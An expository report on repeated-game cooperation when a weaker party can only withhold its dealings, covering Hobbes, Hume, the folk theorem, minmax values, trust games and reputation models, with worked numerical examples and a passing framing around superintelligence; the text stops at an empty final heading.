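# Repeated-game cooperation when the weaker party cannot punish defection

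## The question and the tools needed to answer it

In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same players face the same choice again and again, and can base each move on what happened before. Economists use such games to explain why people, firms and states keep agreements that no court can enforce. The standard explanation is that whoever cheats today will suffer for it later. This explanation fits less well when one side is far stronger than the other. A mining company cannot invade a country that takes over its mine. A merchant cannot fine a foreign king who robs him in the king's own port, but he can sail elsewhere next year.

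Why would anyone keep a bargain with a partner who can only respond to a breach by ending the cooperation? In this report, the stronger party is the side that can break the bargain without suffering harm in return, and the weaker party is the side whose only response is to stop cooperating. A breach means taking the benefit of the other side's cooperation without giving what the two agreed. The hardest case is probably a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task, because it might come to need nothing that humans supply.

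### Hobbes's Fool and Hume's creatures

Philosophers discussed the problem long before game theorists did. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes raises it through a character called the Fool. The Fool asks why a man should keep a covenant when breaking it benefits him, especially if the gain would let him ignore "the power of other men". Hobbes replies that nobody can hope to defend himself by his own strength or wit, without confederates. He argues that a man who breaks covenants shows his confederates that he can't be trusted, so they will keep him among them only by mistake, and he will perish outside their society.

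Hobbes's answer to the Fool relies on exclusion alone to deter defection, without fines or reprisals. Exclusion is fatal only because Hobbes assumed that every man needs allies to stay alive. The argument therefore doesn't apply to someone who could survive without allies, which is roughly the kind of person the Fool was asking about.

In "Of the obligation of promises", a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither will work first because neither expects the help to be returned, so both lose their harvests. Hume thought promises solve this problem because a man who makes one accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks it, so here too the penalty is a refusal to deal.

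A decade later Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could neither resist us nor make us feel their resentment. Humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they would hold their possessions only by our permission. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reads the passage as adding a rough equality of power to Hume's conditions for justice, and argues that humanity is a poor substitute for justice because it "feels extensive, but acts narrow". People can sympathise with almost any suffering being, but they mostly help their own circle.

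The farmers and the creatures differ in more than strength. A farmer whom nobody trusts loses his neighbour's willing labour, which he needs and cannot simply take. The creatures have nothing like this to withhold. "Whatever we covet, they must instantly resign," Hume wrote. They are outside justice because they can neither hurt us nor refuse us. These are separate weaknesses, and a party that cannot hurt us but can refuse us falls somewhere between the farmers and the creatures. Hume came nearest to discussing such a party in a remark about women. In many nations they could own nothing and faced the united bodily force of men, yet he thought they commonly won a share of society's rights by their "insinuation, address, and charms". He did not explain why that should succeed.

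### Patience and equilibrium

A small example introduces most of the tools needed to answer the question. *War and Peace* (Aumann, 2005), a Nobel lecture on repeated games, describes two players, Rowena and Colin. Rowena can divide some money evenly, so that each gets 10, or greedily, so that she gets 100 and Colin gets 1. At the same time, Colin decides whether to accept the division or cancel it, which leaves both with nothing.

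A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. If Rowena and Colin play once, the only equilibrium is for Rowena to divide greedily and Colin to acquiesce. Rowena never does worse by being greedy, and Colin always prefers something to nothing.

Now let them play every year. Colin can adopt a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until the first breach and then switching to a fixed response, in this case cancelling every division for ever. Whether the threat deters Rowena depends on her discount factor, written δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that she puts on the next round relative to this one. It can stand for impatience, for the chance that the relationship will end before the next round, or for both together. A payoff of v in every round, starting now, is worth

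v + δv + δ²v + … = v / (1 − δ),

which comes to ten times v when δ is 0.9. By dividing greedily Rowena gains 90 this year and gives up 10 in every later year. The later losses are worth 10δ / (1 − δ) to her today, and at δ = 0.9 that is exactly 90. If she is any less patient, she takes the money.

The calculation assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. Without that assumption, cooperation can unravel. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When they repeat the game a fixed number of times, they have no future cooperation to lose in the final round, so both defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with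 Incomplete Information*, noted that anecdotes and experiments suggest that players do cooperate in long but finite games. One explanation they discuss is a small doubt about the partner's motives. If a player might carry out threats even at a loss, the other does better to treat that player carefully, which gives the player a reason to keep up the doubt.

Colin's threat also has a credibility problem. Once Rowena has taken her 100, Colin loses the 1 a year he could have by giving in if he cancels every future division. Aumann pointed out that punishing forever is then no longer in Colin's interest, and if Rowena foresees this, she has no reason to believe him. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each player's strategy to be a best response from every point in the game onward, including points reached only after somebody has broken the plan. Aumann's solution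 is to have Colin cancel for a limited time, and to have Rowena divide greedily against him if he doesn't. This works in theory, but it is an odd remedy for a weak party, because Colin stays firm only to avoid Rowena penalising him for being lenient with her. Credibility is likely to be the most serious problem for a party that also hurts itself by refusing.

### The minmax value and the folk theorem

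A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when he responds as well as possible. To calculate it, we find the player's best reply to each thing the others might do, then take the lowest of the payoffs those replies give. Rowena's minmax value is 0, because if Colin cancels she gets nothing whatever she does. Colin's is 1, because he can acquiesce and get 1 even if Rowena is greedy. Colin, the poorer player, can therefore hold Rowena to a lower payoff than she can hold him to.

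The folk theorem connects these minmax values to the payoffs that repetition can sustain. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, for any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of two players more than their minmax value, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game yields that pair if the players are patient enough. A pair is feasible if the game can produce it, including by alternating between outcomes. The average payoff is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, which converts it to a per-round figure. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, showed that it is enough if no two players rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same way.

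This statement includes no condition about harm. Fudenberg and Maskin write of the fear of retaliation, and Aumann compared Colin's threat to mutually assured destruction. But if Rowena and Colin had nothing before they met, Colin's threat amounts to ending the arrangement. A stronger party's minmax value may be what it earns on its own. In that case, the theorem covers a bargain that gives it more than that, even though nobody can hurt it.

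An older version of the theorem suits the weaker party even better. James Friedman showed in 1971 that players can support any outcome they both prefer to an equilibrium of the single round by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently. Abreu and colleagues mention the label "Nash threats" for such results. Not dealing with each other is often such an equilibrium. If the weaker party expects robbery, it may do no worse by staying away, and if it stays away, the stronger party has no promise to keep. The threat is then credible without Rowena having to discipline Colin.

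The theorem shows only what patient players could sustain, including a bargain that gives the stronger party nearly everything. It also does not specify how patient the players must be. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular bargain still needs to work out the numbers for it.

### Punishing, withholding and resisting

Game theorists tend to call any response to a breach a punishment, but the question here depends on distinguishing punishing from withholding and resisting. Suppose the stronger party would earn 2 a round if the two had never dealt with each other. Punishing drives its payoff below 2, while withholding ends the dealings and returns its payoff to 2. Resisting applies to seizure, in which the stronger party takes by force what the weaker party declines to supply. If seizure could raise the stronger party's payoff from 2 to 6, the weaker party resists by hiding its goods,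 fortifying them, or simply being too troublesome to rob.

Deterrence theory uses similar terms. Deterrence by punishment threatens an aggressor with penalties, while deterrence by denial thwarts the attack itself. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces this distinction to Glenn Snyder's 1961 work. Denial is close to resisting. Withholding is closest to what *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019) calls deterrence by entanglement, in which two sides depend on each other so much that a successful attack would seriously harm the attacker too. The paper compares them to two enemies in one rowboat, neither of whom will drill a hole in the other's end. The analogy is imperfect because the boat takes on water whatever the victim decides, whereas a weaker party must choose to stop cooperating after a breach and may prefer not to.

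Lester Telser, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a theory in which the only sanction is to stop dealing with the other party. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) defined a self-enforcing agreement as one in which no outsider settles disputes or imposes penalties, and each side stops if and only if what it gains by stopping now exceeds the expected present value of carrying on. A victim who discovers a violation can only end the agreement, as Telser (1987) wrote in a book chapter of the same title. Telser applied the theory to buyers and sellers, where it is natural to assume that a customer who leaves takes his business with him. That assumption needs checking when the parties are very unequal, because the stronger one may be able to go on collecting after the weaker one has quit.

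The threat to withhold is also limited, because a party can never withhold more than it was giving. A punisher can threaten a larger penalty if a small one does not deter.

### A running example

In all the calculations that follow, the weaker party's cooperation creates 10 each round. The agreement gives x to the stronger party and 10 − x to the weaker party. If the stronger party breaks the agreement, it keeps all 10 in that round and gets p in every later round. Unless stated otherwise, δ is 0.9 and x is 4.

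| | Stronger party | Weaker party |
|---|---|---|
| Each round while both keep the bargain | x = 4 | 10 − x = 6 |
| The round of the breach | 10 | 0 |
| Each later round | p | 0, if refusing costs it nothing |

The payoff after breach, p, is an average that counts everything the stronger party gets after breaking its word: what it earns alone, what a replacement partner supplies, what it seizes, and what it receives if the weaker party relents and comes back. The stronger party's minmax value is the lowest p could be, but the weaker party's actual response may leave p much higher.

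With these values a kept bargain is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 to the stronger party. If p is 0, a breach is worth 10 and no more, so the stronger party has every reason to keep its word. The example is a kind one in this respect. Rowena's greed brought her an extra 90, nine times her yearly share, whereas a breach here brings an extra 6, one and a half times the stronger party's share. What could spoil the bargain is p, and most of the checks are ways of finding out how large p really is. They come in this order:

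1. How low can the weaker party push p by its own refusal, given what the stronger party can earn without it?
2. At that p, does the trade lost in later rounds outweigh the 6 gained now, for a stronger party with this δ? An inequality in x, p and δ gives the answer.
3. Can the stronger party seize what the weaker party withholds? If it can, p rises, perhaps above 4, and then no amount of patience will protect the bargain.
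4. Would the weaker party really stop? The 0 in the last row of the table is a convenience. A party that lives off the trade may fall below zero when it refuses, and the stronger party may know it.
5. If the bargain fails one of these checks, can the parties rearrange it? They might exchange in smaller steps, many weak traders might leave together, or the weaker party might find someone else to deal with. The stronger party may have other partners too, which pushes p back up.

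## Working out how low the stronger party's payoff can be pushed

After a breach, the stronger party's payoff p can't settle below its minmax value, so that value is the first number to work out. This was easy in Rowena and Colin's game because neither of them could gain by being unpredictable, but in other games a player often can.

Ozdaglar (2010), in *Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, works through a game in which a player has three options and her opponent has two. Her payoffs are:

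| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| U | −2 | 1 |
| M | 1 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

If her opponent always plays L, the stronger party picks M and gets 1. If he always plays R, she picks U and again gets 1. So he can't push her payoff below 1 if she can predict his move. Now suppose he plays L with probability q. Her expected payoff is 1 − 3q from U and 3q − 2 from M, while D always gives her 0. U gives her more than 0 only if q is below 1/3, and M only if q is above 2/3. When q is between those values, D is her best choice, so her minmax value is 0.

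No equilibrium can give her less than that, whether the game is repeated or not. In equilibrium she knows how her opponent plays, so she can pick her best reply in every round and ignore the future.

A weaker party that can only trade or refuse has far fewer options. If it trades, the stronger party can take all 10. If it refuses, the stronger party gets whatever it can earn some other way, which is its minmax value. The mathematics is simple, but it is difficult to find out what the stronger party would really earn, because that depends on its other suppliers, its stocks and its own skills.

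### Friedman's threat

Friedman's 1971 theorem relies on a permanent return to a one-round equilibrium and doesn't use minmax values. His paper, *A non-cooperative equilibrium for supergames*, treats oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, as a supergame, meaning an endless run of ordinary games. Friedman argued that the usual notions of "threat" made no sense in such games, and offered "temptation" as the nearest equivalent. That seems a better word for the weaker party's situation too. The scheme doesn't require anyone to be brave or vindictive, because after a breach each player does what suits it best given what the others are doing.

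This mild response is sometimes as harsh as the worst punishment the players could impose. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, gives a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection, and 3 from defecting on a cooperator. A defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so the prospect of mutual defection deters him if δ is at least 1/2. The players have no harsher threat, because a player who faces constant defection can always defect too, which makes the minmax value 1 as well. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, states more generally that if some one-round equilibrium gives everyone their minmax value, reverting to it can support every payoff that the folk theorem allows.

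Harm matters only when the minmax value is lower than the payoff in the one-round equilibrium. Ray takes an example from Dilip Abreu's work on two competing firms. Each firm earns 10 if both restrict output and 7 in the one-round equilibrium, while a firm that cheats on a restrained rival earns 15 for a round. Reverting to 7 deters cheating if δ is at least 5/8. But a firm can also flood the market, which can hold its rival to 0 while the flooder still earns 7. The threat of flooding lowers the required δ from 5/8 (about 0.63) to 8/15 (about 0.53).

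The improvement is fairly modest. The prospect of earning 0 forever would deter a cheat at any δ above 1/3. The required δ is higher because the firm flooding the market could earn 15 in any round by cutting its output, and it must care enough about the future not to.

### Making a costly punishment credible

Flooding the market leaves the firm as well off as ordinary competition would, but many punishments hurt the punisher far more. In another of Ozdaglar's games, the row player gets 6 by keeping an agreement and 7 by cheating, and cheating cuts the column player's payoff from 6 to 1. The column player can hold him to 0, but only by taking −100 herself each time. If she plays her best response instead, he keeps getting 7.

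Threatening her with something worse if she fails to punish can go wrong, as Fudenberg and Maskin showed in their 1986 paper. In one of their games, the punisher gets −2 a round while the offender gets 0. To make the punisher act, the offender must threaten him with a longer punishment. Carrying out that punishment hurts the offender, who must then face the threat of a still longer one. This chain of threats can go on forever if players don't discount the future, but with discounting, distant rounds count for so little that extra length stops making a punishment more severe, and each further threat requires a δ closer to 1.

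Fudenberg and Maskin's own construction for two players avoids the chain. Both players keep the agreement until one of them breaks it. Each then minmaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, and then they return to the agreement. If either deviates during those rounds, the count starts again.

In Ozdaglar's game, one round of this punishment is enough. The cheater gains 1 and loses 6 in the next round, which deters anyone with a δ above 1/6. The column player, who has to punish, is harder to motivate. If she delays the punishment by a round, she gets 1 instead of −100 now, and −100 instead of 6 in the next round. Punishing at once is better for her only if 106δ ≥ 101, which requires a δ of at least 0.953. At δ = 0.9 she would not punish under any arrangement, because she can get at most 6 a round afterwards.

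With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that minmaxes everyone at once, so Fudenberg and Maskin used three phases:

- In phase A everyone keeps the agreement.
- If one player breaks it, phase B begins. The others minmax that player for a fixed number of rounds, long enough to wipe out the gain.
- In phase C, which lasts for ever, the offender gets somewhat less than under the original agreement. Each of the others gets a small bonus, ε, on top of what that player would have received in phase C as the offender.

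If anyone deviates during phase B or C, phase B starts again with that player as the target. Peter Sorensen of MIT later found a small error in how the 1986 proof chooses the phase C payoffs, and Abreu and colleagues showed how to fix it.

The bonus makes it credible that a player will punish at a loss to itself, because the bonus continues forever while the punishing ends after a few rounds. Suppose a punisher gives up 5 in each of three rounds and then collects an extra 0.5 a round. At δ = 0.9, the loss has a present value of 13.6 and the bonus 3.6. At δ = 0.99, the loss is 14.9 and the bonus 48.5. For any positive bonus and any finite loss, the bonus is worth more when δ is close enough to 1.

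For this to work, the players must be able to reward the punishers without rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample is a game in which every outcome gives the three players equal payoffs. Each has a minmax value of 0, yet no equilibrium gives them less than 1/4 on average. This probably rules out some potential allies of the weaker party, such as suppliers whose whole income rises and falls with the stronger party's profits.

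Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, showed that if every player does better as a punisher than as a victim, patient players will punish without a reward, to avoid becoming the next victim.

The proof therefore involves harm only in phase B, and only if minmaxing leaves the offender worse off than ending the dealings would. A party that can only withhold cooperation is limited to Friedman's version of the theorem, and needs no bonus for punishing as long as it loses nothing by refusing to deal. Even recent work often goes no further than this version. *Test-then-Punish* (2026), which aims to extend the folk theorem to players who can't observe each other's moves perfectly, states the basic theorem with a one-round equilibrium as the punishment and notes that minmax punishments would require incentives for the punishers.

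### Three weaker parties compared

Suppose the stronger party in the running example could face one of three weaker parties. The first can impose a loss of 5 in every round after a breach, so p can fall to −5. The second can only stop cooperating, which leaves the stronger party with 0. The third can also stop cooperating, but the stronger party still gets 6 without it.

If the stronger party's share is x per round, keeping the bargain is worth 10x to it at δ = 0.9. Breaching brings 10 now and p in every later round, for a total of 10 + 9p. At δ = 0.5, keeping the bargain is worth 2x and breaching is worth 10 + p. As δ approaches 1, x only has to exceed p, as in the folk theorem. The table shows the smallest x at which the stronger party would keep the bargain.

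| After a breach, the weaker party | p | δ close to 1 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imposes a loss of 5 a round | −5 | just above −5 | −3.5 | 2.5 |
| stops cooperating | 0 | just above 0 | 1 | 5 |
| stops, but the stronger party still has 6 | 6 | just above 6 | 6.4 | 8 |

A negative x means that the stronger party hands over the whole 10 and pays something on top. This leaves it worse off than if it had never met the weaker party, so these bargains look more like extortion than trade. If the stronger party is very patient, withholding is enough to sustain any bargain that it prefers to going without, and the ability to punish adds only the bargains with a negative x.

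The ability to punish can make up for some of the stronger party's impatience. At δ = 0.5, the agreed share of 4 is enough to keep the stronger party cooperating if the weaker party can punish, but not if it can only withhold.

The stronger party can get 6 without the third weaker party, so a bargain at x = 4 fails at every δ. At δ = 0.9, this weaker party can keep at most 3.6 of the 10, whereas one facing p = 0 could keep up to 9. The third party's cooperation creates as much as before, but the stronger party loses less by doing without it.

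### When each opponent plays only once

The loss of 5 in the table counts only if somebody would inflict it. Patient punishers can reward one another later, but many weak parties don't stay around for that. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, studied a player who stays for every round and faces a succession of opponents. Each opponent plays once, cares only about that round, and knows everything that happened earlier. Their first example has these payoffs, with the long-run player's given first:

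| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | −2, −1 |
| D | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |

An opponent who plays R holds the long-run player to −2 whatever she does. If he were also a long-run player, −2 would be her minmax value. But R gives him −1 and L gives him 2, whichever row she picks, so someone who plays only once will never choose R. The harshest column he might play is L. Her best reply to L is U, which gives her 0, so her minmax value against such opponents is 0.

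The long-run player's opponent won't always play L either. If he expects her to play U, he does better with M, which gives him 3. He is willing to play L only if he thinks she will play D at least half the time, and in that case she averages −1/2 or less. She therefore has to cooperate in her own punishment, which she will do only if her opponents treat her better afterwards and restart the punishment if she resists.

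Fudenberg and colleagues then proved a folk theorem for such games. They call a payoff feasible only if it is an average of outcomes in which every short-run player maximizes his own payoff in that round, and they calculate minmax values under the same restriction. Their Proposition 1 is that in any Nash equilibrium, at any discount factor, the long-run players' payoffs are feasible in this sense and each of these players gets at least her minmax value.

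Proposition 2 is close to the converse. Any feasible combination of payoffs that gives every long-run player more than her minmax value is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, if the long-run players are patient enough. When there are several long-run players, the set of these combinations must also have as many dimensions as there are long-run players. In the example, a patient long-run player might get anything from just above 0 to 2.

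Proposition 2 assumes that everyone can see the probabilities with which a player randomises, not just the action she ends up taking. Without this assumption, a long-run player's maximum payoff may be lower. In another of the paper's games, it falls from 3 to 2, however patient she is.

A merchant who will visit a port only once resembles the short-run opponent. He won't harm himself to burn down the king's warehouse, because only later merchants would benefit. But if he has heard about earlier robberies and expects another, he will withhold his trade by staying away, at least if he can sell his goods elsewhere, because that is best for him.

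### Two common mistakes

A response by the weaker party should count in calculating p only if the weaker party would still choose it when the time came, given how much it would lose by doing so and how long it expects to be around. In Ozdaglar's game with the −100, the worst response physically available to the column player gives p = 0. But at δ = 0.9 the column player would never carry out that threat, so the stronger party can expect 7 a round from cheating, which is more than the 6 he gets by keeping the agreement. Using 0 as p would make the agreement look very safe even though he has no reason to keep it.

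The folk theorem only describes what is possible, although people also read it as a prediction. Ray complains that the theory ends up "explaining too much" and doesn't justify assuming that the players will reach the best equilibrium. They might even do worse than in a single round. Ozdaglar gives a game in which both players get 2 if they play once, but only 1 each in one equilibrium of the repeated game, which exists for any δ of at least 1/2. There is also no general method for finding equilibria quickly. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with three players is computationally intractable, unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

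In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, as theory predicts, but many still defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 people who played prisoner's dilemmas under 32 sets of conditions. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it couldn't. These experiments are relevant to withholding because players in a prisoner's dilemma can do nothing worse to each other than stop cooperating, but the players were equals.

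The victim's loss from a defection seems to explain part of the gap. Dal Bó and Fréchette rescaled the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Defecting on a cooperator then pays 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −ℓ. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least g / (1 + g), a threshold that doesn't depend on ℓ. Yet people cooperated less when ℓ was larger, presumably because they weren't sure what their partner would do.

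Suppose a player can either always defect or cooperate until the first defection, and thinks her partner is equally likely to do either. Cooperating is then worth the risk only if δ is at least (g + ℓ) / (1 + g + ℓ). When g is 1 and ℓ is 8, cooperation is possible once δ reaches 0.5, but this player needs a δ of at least 0.9. In an experiment with those payoffs and a δ of 0.75, very few people cooperated. A weaker party that stands to lose a lot by trusting first may therefore never start a bargain that the stronger party would have kept.

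Talking before play can greatly increase cooperation. In the group experiments of *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), cooperation was close to zero without communication and very high when players could chat first. But when δ was 1/2, only just high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, cooperation broke down even with chat, falling from 30% of players at first to 4.4% in later rounds. A bargain that only just meets the condition for equilibrium is therefore probably unreliable.

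## Testing whether lost future trade outweighs the gain from cheating

How comfortably a bargain meets the condition for equilibrium depends on what the stronger party gains in the round of the breach and how much trade it loses afterwards. The simplest setting for this comparison is the trust game, which the economist David Kreps used in *Corporate culture and economic theory* (1990). A buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If she does, he decides whether to honour her trust or abuse it. An online summary of the chapter, *Kreps (1990)* (2016), gives these payoffs:

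| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't trust him | 0 | 0 |
| She trusts him and he honours it | 1 | 1 |
| She trusts him and he abuses it | −1 | 2 |

If they play once, the seller would abuse the buyer's trust to get 2 instead of 1, so the buyer stays away and both get nothing. Now suppose one seller faces a succession of buyers, each of whom plays once and knows how he treated the earlier ones. They trust him until the first abuse and never again. Honouring their trust is then worth 1 / (1 − δ) to him and abusing it is worth 2, so he stays honest if δ is at least 1/2.

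The buyers' threat is credible for the same reason as the merchant's threat to avoid a port where he expects robbery. The weak point is the assumption that the seller earns 0 after an abuse because he has no other customers or trade. Most stronger parties would still earn something.

### The condition for keeping the bargain

In the running example, where a breach brings 10 now and p in every later round, the stronger party keeps the bargain if

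x / (1 − δ) ≥ 10 + δp / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

x ≥ (1 − δ)·10 + δp.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the payoff in the round of the breach and the payoff afterwards. At δ = 0.9 it equals 1 + 0.9p. This formula gives the minimum shares in the earlier comparison of three weaker parties, such as 1 when p = 0 and 6.4 when p = 6. An agreement that gives the stronger party 4 holds only if p is at most about 3.33.

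The same condition shows how patient the stronger party must be. If p is less than x, the stronger party keeps the bargain when δ is at least (10 − x) / (10 − p). With x = 4, the minimum δ is 0.6 if p is 0, 0.75 if p is 2, 0.86 if p is 3, and 0.98 if p is 3.9.

Once p reaches 4, no δ is high enough to deter a breach. A breach brings 10 now and 4 in every later round, while keeping the bargain brings 4 in every round, so the stronger party gains 6 by breaching however much it cares about the future. If p is 5, patience increases the gain from a breach, which is worth 15 more than keeping the bargain at δ = 0.9 and 105 more at δ = 0.99. Knowing that a powerful partner thinks long-term is therefore not reassuring without also knowing what it would earn after a breach.

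A party that never looks beyond the current round behaves as if its δ were 0, whatever it stands to lose later. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) tested this with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open AI model, in five repeated games. When the model only predicted its opponent's next move and responded to it, it generally failed to sustain cooperation that depended on later payoffs. It succeeded when it inferred the opponent's strategy and compared plans for the rest of the game.

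### Who has to move first

In the trust game, the buyer can refuse to trade but cannot cheat. Many weaker parties can gain by cheating, and in those cases the order of moves matters.

Fudenberg and colleagues compared three versions of the prisoner's dilemma between a long-run player and opponents who each play once. Cooperation can last if the opponent moves first and the long-run player sees that move before responding. The opponent cooperates because the long-run player would respond to cheating in the same round, and the long-run player cooperates because she stands to gain from later rounds. Cooperation is impossible if they move simultaneously or if the opponent moves second. An opponent who plays only once gains by cheating whatever the long-run player does, so the long-run player has no reason to cooperate.

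Suppose a merchant who will visit a port only once must pay the king a fee for protection. If he pays on arrival, the king has a reason to protect him, because later merchants will hear how he was treated. If the fee is due on departure, the merchant will leave without paying, and a king who foresees this won't protect him. So the bargain works only if the merchant takes the risk of paying first.

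A weaker party that stays for every round can also perform second and still be trustworthy, because it has future trade of its own to lose. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if both sides are long-run players, cooperation can be an equilibrium in all three versions.

### The profit needed to keep a seller honest

The stronger party keeps its word only if it earns more from the bargain in later rounds than it could earn after a breach. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied firms whose customers can't judge quality before they buy. No court enforces the firms' promises, so a cheated customer can only stop buying. Klein and Leffler assumed that customers share information freely, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all of them in the next period.

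The threat of losing customers isn't enough to keep firms honest in a perfectly competitive market. Competition pushes the price of good products down to what they cost to make. A firm that makes no profit on future sales loses nothing when its customers leave, so it gains by selling them bad products once at the full price. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality.

The price therefore has to stay far enough above cost that the future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that consumers pay. They found a similar idea in Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths and jewellers earn more than other workmen of equal skill because customers trust them with precious metals.

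A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, since the firm collects it on bad products too. But Klein and Leffler showed that some price is still high enough to deter cheating unless a cheating firm could increase its output by too much (for example, by more than 20 times its honest output at an interest rate of 5%).

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the smallest premium that works when output is fixed. Let a good product cost c to make and a shoddy one c₀, and let r be the interest rate per period. A "fly-by-night" firm sells one shoddy product at the full price, earns the price minus c₀, and disappears. An honest firm earns the price minus c in every period, which is worth (1 + r) / r times as much as earning it once. Honesty is at least as profitable if

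price ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

A δ of 0.9 corresponds to an r of about 0.11. If a good product costs 8 and a shoddy one costs 3, the price must be at least 8.56. The premium is small because the firm is fairly patient and has no profitable alternative once it loses its customers.

In the published version of the paper (1983), Shapiro pointed out that the premium also repays firms for building their reputations. A new firm must sell good products at the price of shoddy ones until buyers learn their quality. In the model, this early loss exactly offsets the later profits. A stronger party may therefore have good reason to keep its word even if the relationship earns it nothing overall, because it can't recover its early losses.

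Klein and Leffler made a similar point about expensive signs and shopfronts, which are worth little to a firm whose customers have gone. In the running example, p rises with anything the stronger party could recover and use elsewhere after a breach, but not with money it has sunk into the relationship. Their model rules out theft, so customers who walk away keep their money, which a weaker party can't always count on.

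A weaker party can also bargain too hard. If p is 3 and δ is 0.9, the stronger party needs at least 3.7 a round to keep the agreement. A weaker party that talks it down from 4 to 3.5 would gain half a unit a round if the agreement held, but the stronger party would then do better by cheating.

### What a reputation guarantees, and to whom

These calculations assume that buyers trust the seller until he abuses that trust. Buyers could also refuse to trust him from the start. If every buyer expects abuse and the seller knows he can't change this, he has no reason to treat the occasional trusting buyer honestly. The buyers' suspicion is then correct, and the seller's payoff stays at 0 however patient he is.

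Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, narrowed the possible outcomes by adding a little doubt about the long-run player. Suppose her partners think there is some chance, however small, that she always plays her Stackelberg strategy, the fixed action she would most like to commit to given how they would respond. If she is patient enough, every Nash equilibrium then gives her nearly as much as a binding commitment would.

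Wolitzky (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 9*, part of an MIT course, illustrated here with the payoffs of the trust game. Suppose for now that buyer and seller move simultaneously, so that later buyers can see what the seller chose even when nobody trusted him. Buyers initially think there is a 1% chance that he is a committed type who always honours trust. A buyer stays away only if she puts the chance of honest treatment at 1/2 or less. If the seller then chooses to honour trust, Bayes' rule implies that the buyers' belief that he is committed at least doubles, because the committed type was certain to make a choice they had given a chance of at most 1/2.

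A belief of 1% can double only six times before it would pass 100%, so at most six buyers stay away. If the starting belief is one in a million, at most 19 do. An ordinary seller can copy the committed type by honouring trust in every round. With a starting belief of 1%, this earns him an average of at least 0.94 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.9 he is guaranteed only 0.53, because the first six rounds carry more weight.

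The argument fails if the buyer moves first, as in Kreps's version. Fudenberg and Levine warned that their result needs modifying when moves are not simultaneous, because different strategies may then look the same to observers. A seller whom nobody trusts has no chance to honour that trust, so buyers can't tell whether he is honest, and the guarantee can disappear completely. Somebody has to trust the stronger party before it can build a reputation, and a weak party may not be able to take that risk.

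Where the guarantee holds, it protects the long-run player's payoff, possibly at her partners' expense. Wolitzky's main example is the chain-store game, in which an established shop faces a series of possible competitors. If a competitor enters and the shop fights, both lose 1. If the shop gives way, it gets 0 and the competitor makes a profit. The shop does best when competitors stay out, so its best commitment is to fight every competitor that enters. If competitors think there is a small chance that the shop always fights, they stay out until the last few rounds, even when everyone knows how many rounds there are.

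The running example has a less violent version of this problem. Suppose the stronger party could commit to a particular share as well as to keeping its word. Its best commitment would be to take 9.9 of the 10 each round and no more, because the weaker party would still prefer 0.1 to nothing. The stronger party might then have an excellent reputation for honesty while taking nearly everything.

The stronger party might do even better by cheating some of the time. Wolitzky notes that later work by Fudenberg and Levine extended the theorem to commitments that involve randomising. With the trust game's payoffs, buyers will trust a seller who honours their trust slightly more than half the time. A seller known for this would earn nearly 1.5 a round, while the buyers would gain almost nothing on average. A stronger party's concern for its reputation is therefore not evidence of fair terms.

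A weaker party that stays for many rounds is harder to pressure in this way. It can suspect that the stronger party will change its behaviour as soon as it gets the response it wants, and past consistency doesn't rule that out. So the theorem doesn't generally apply to long-lived opponents, even when the stronger party is much more patient.

### Why reputations fade

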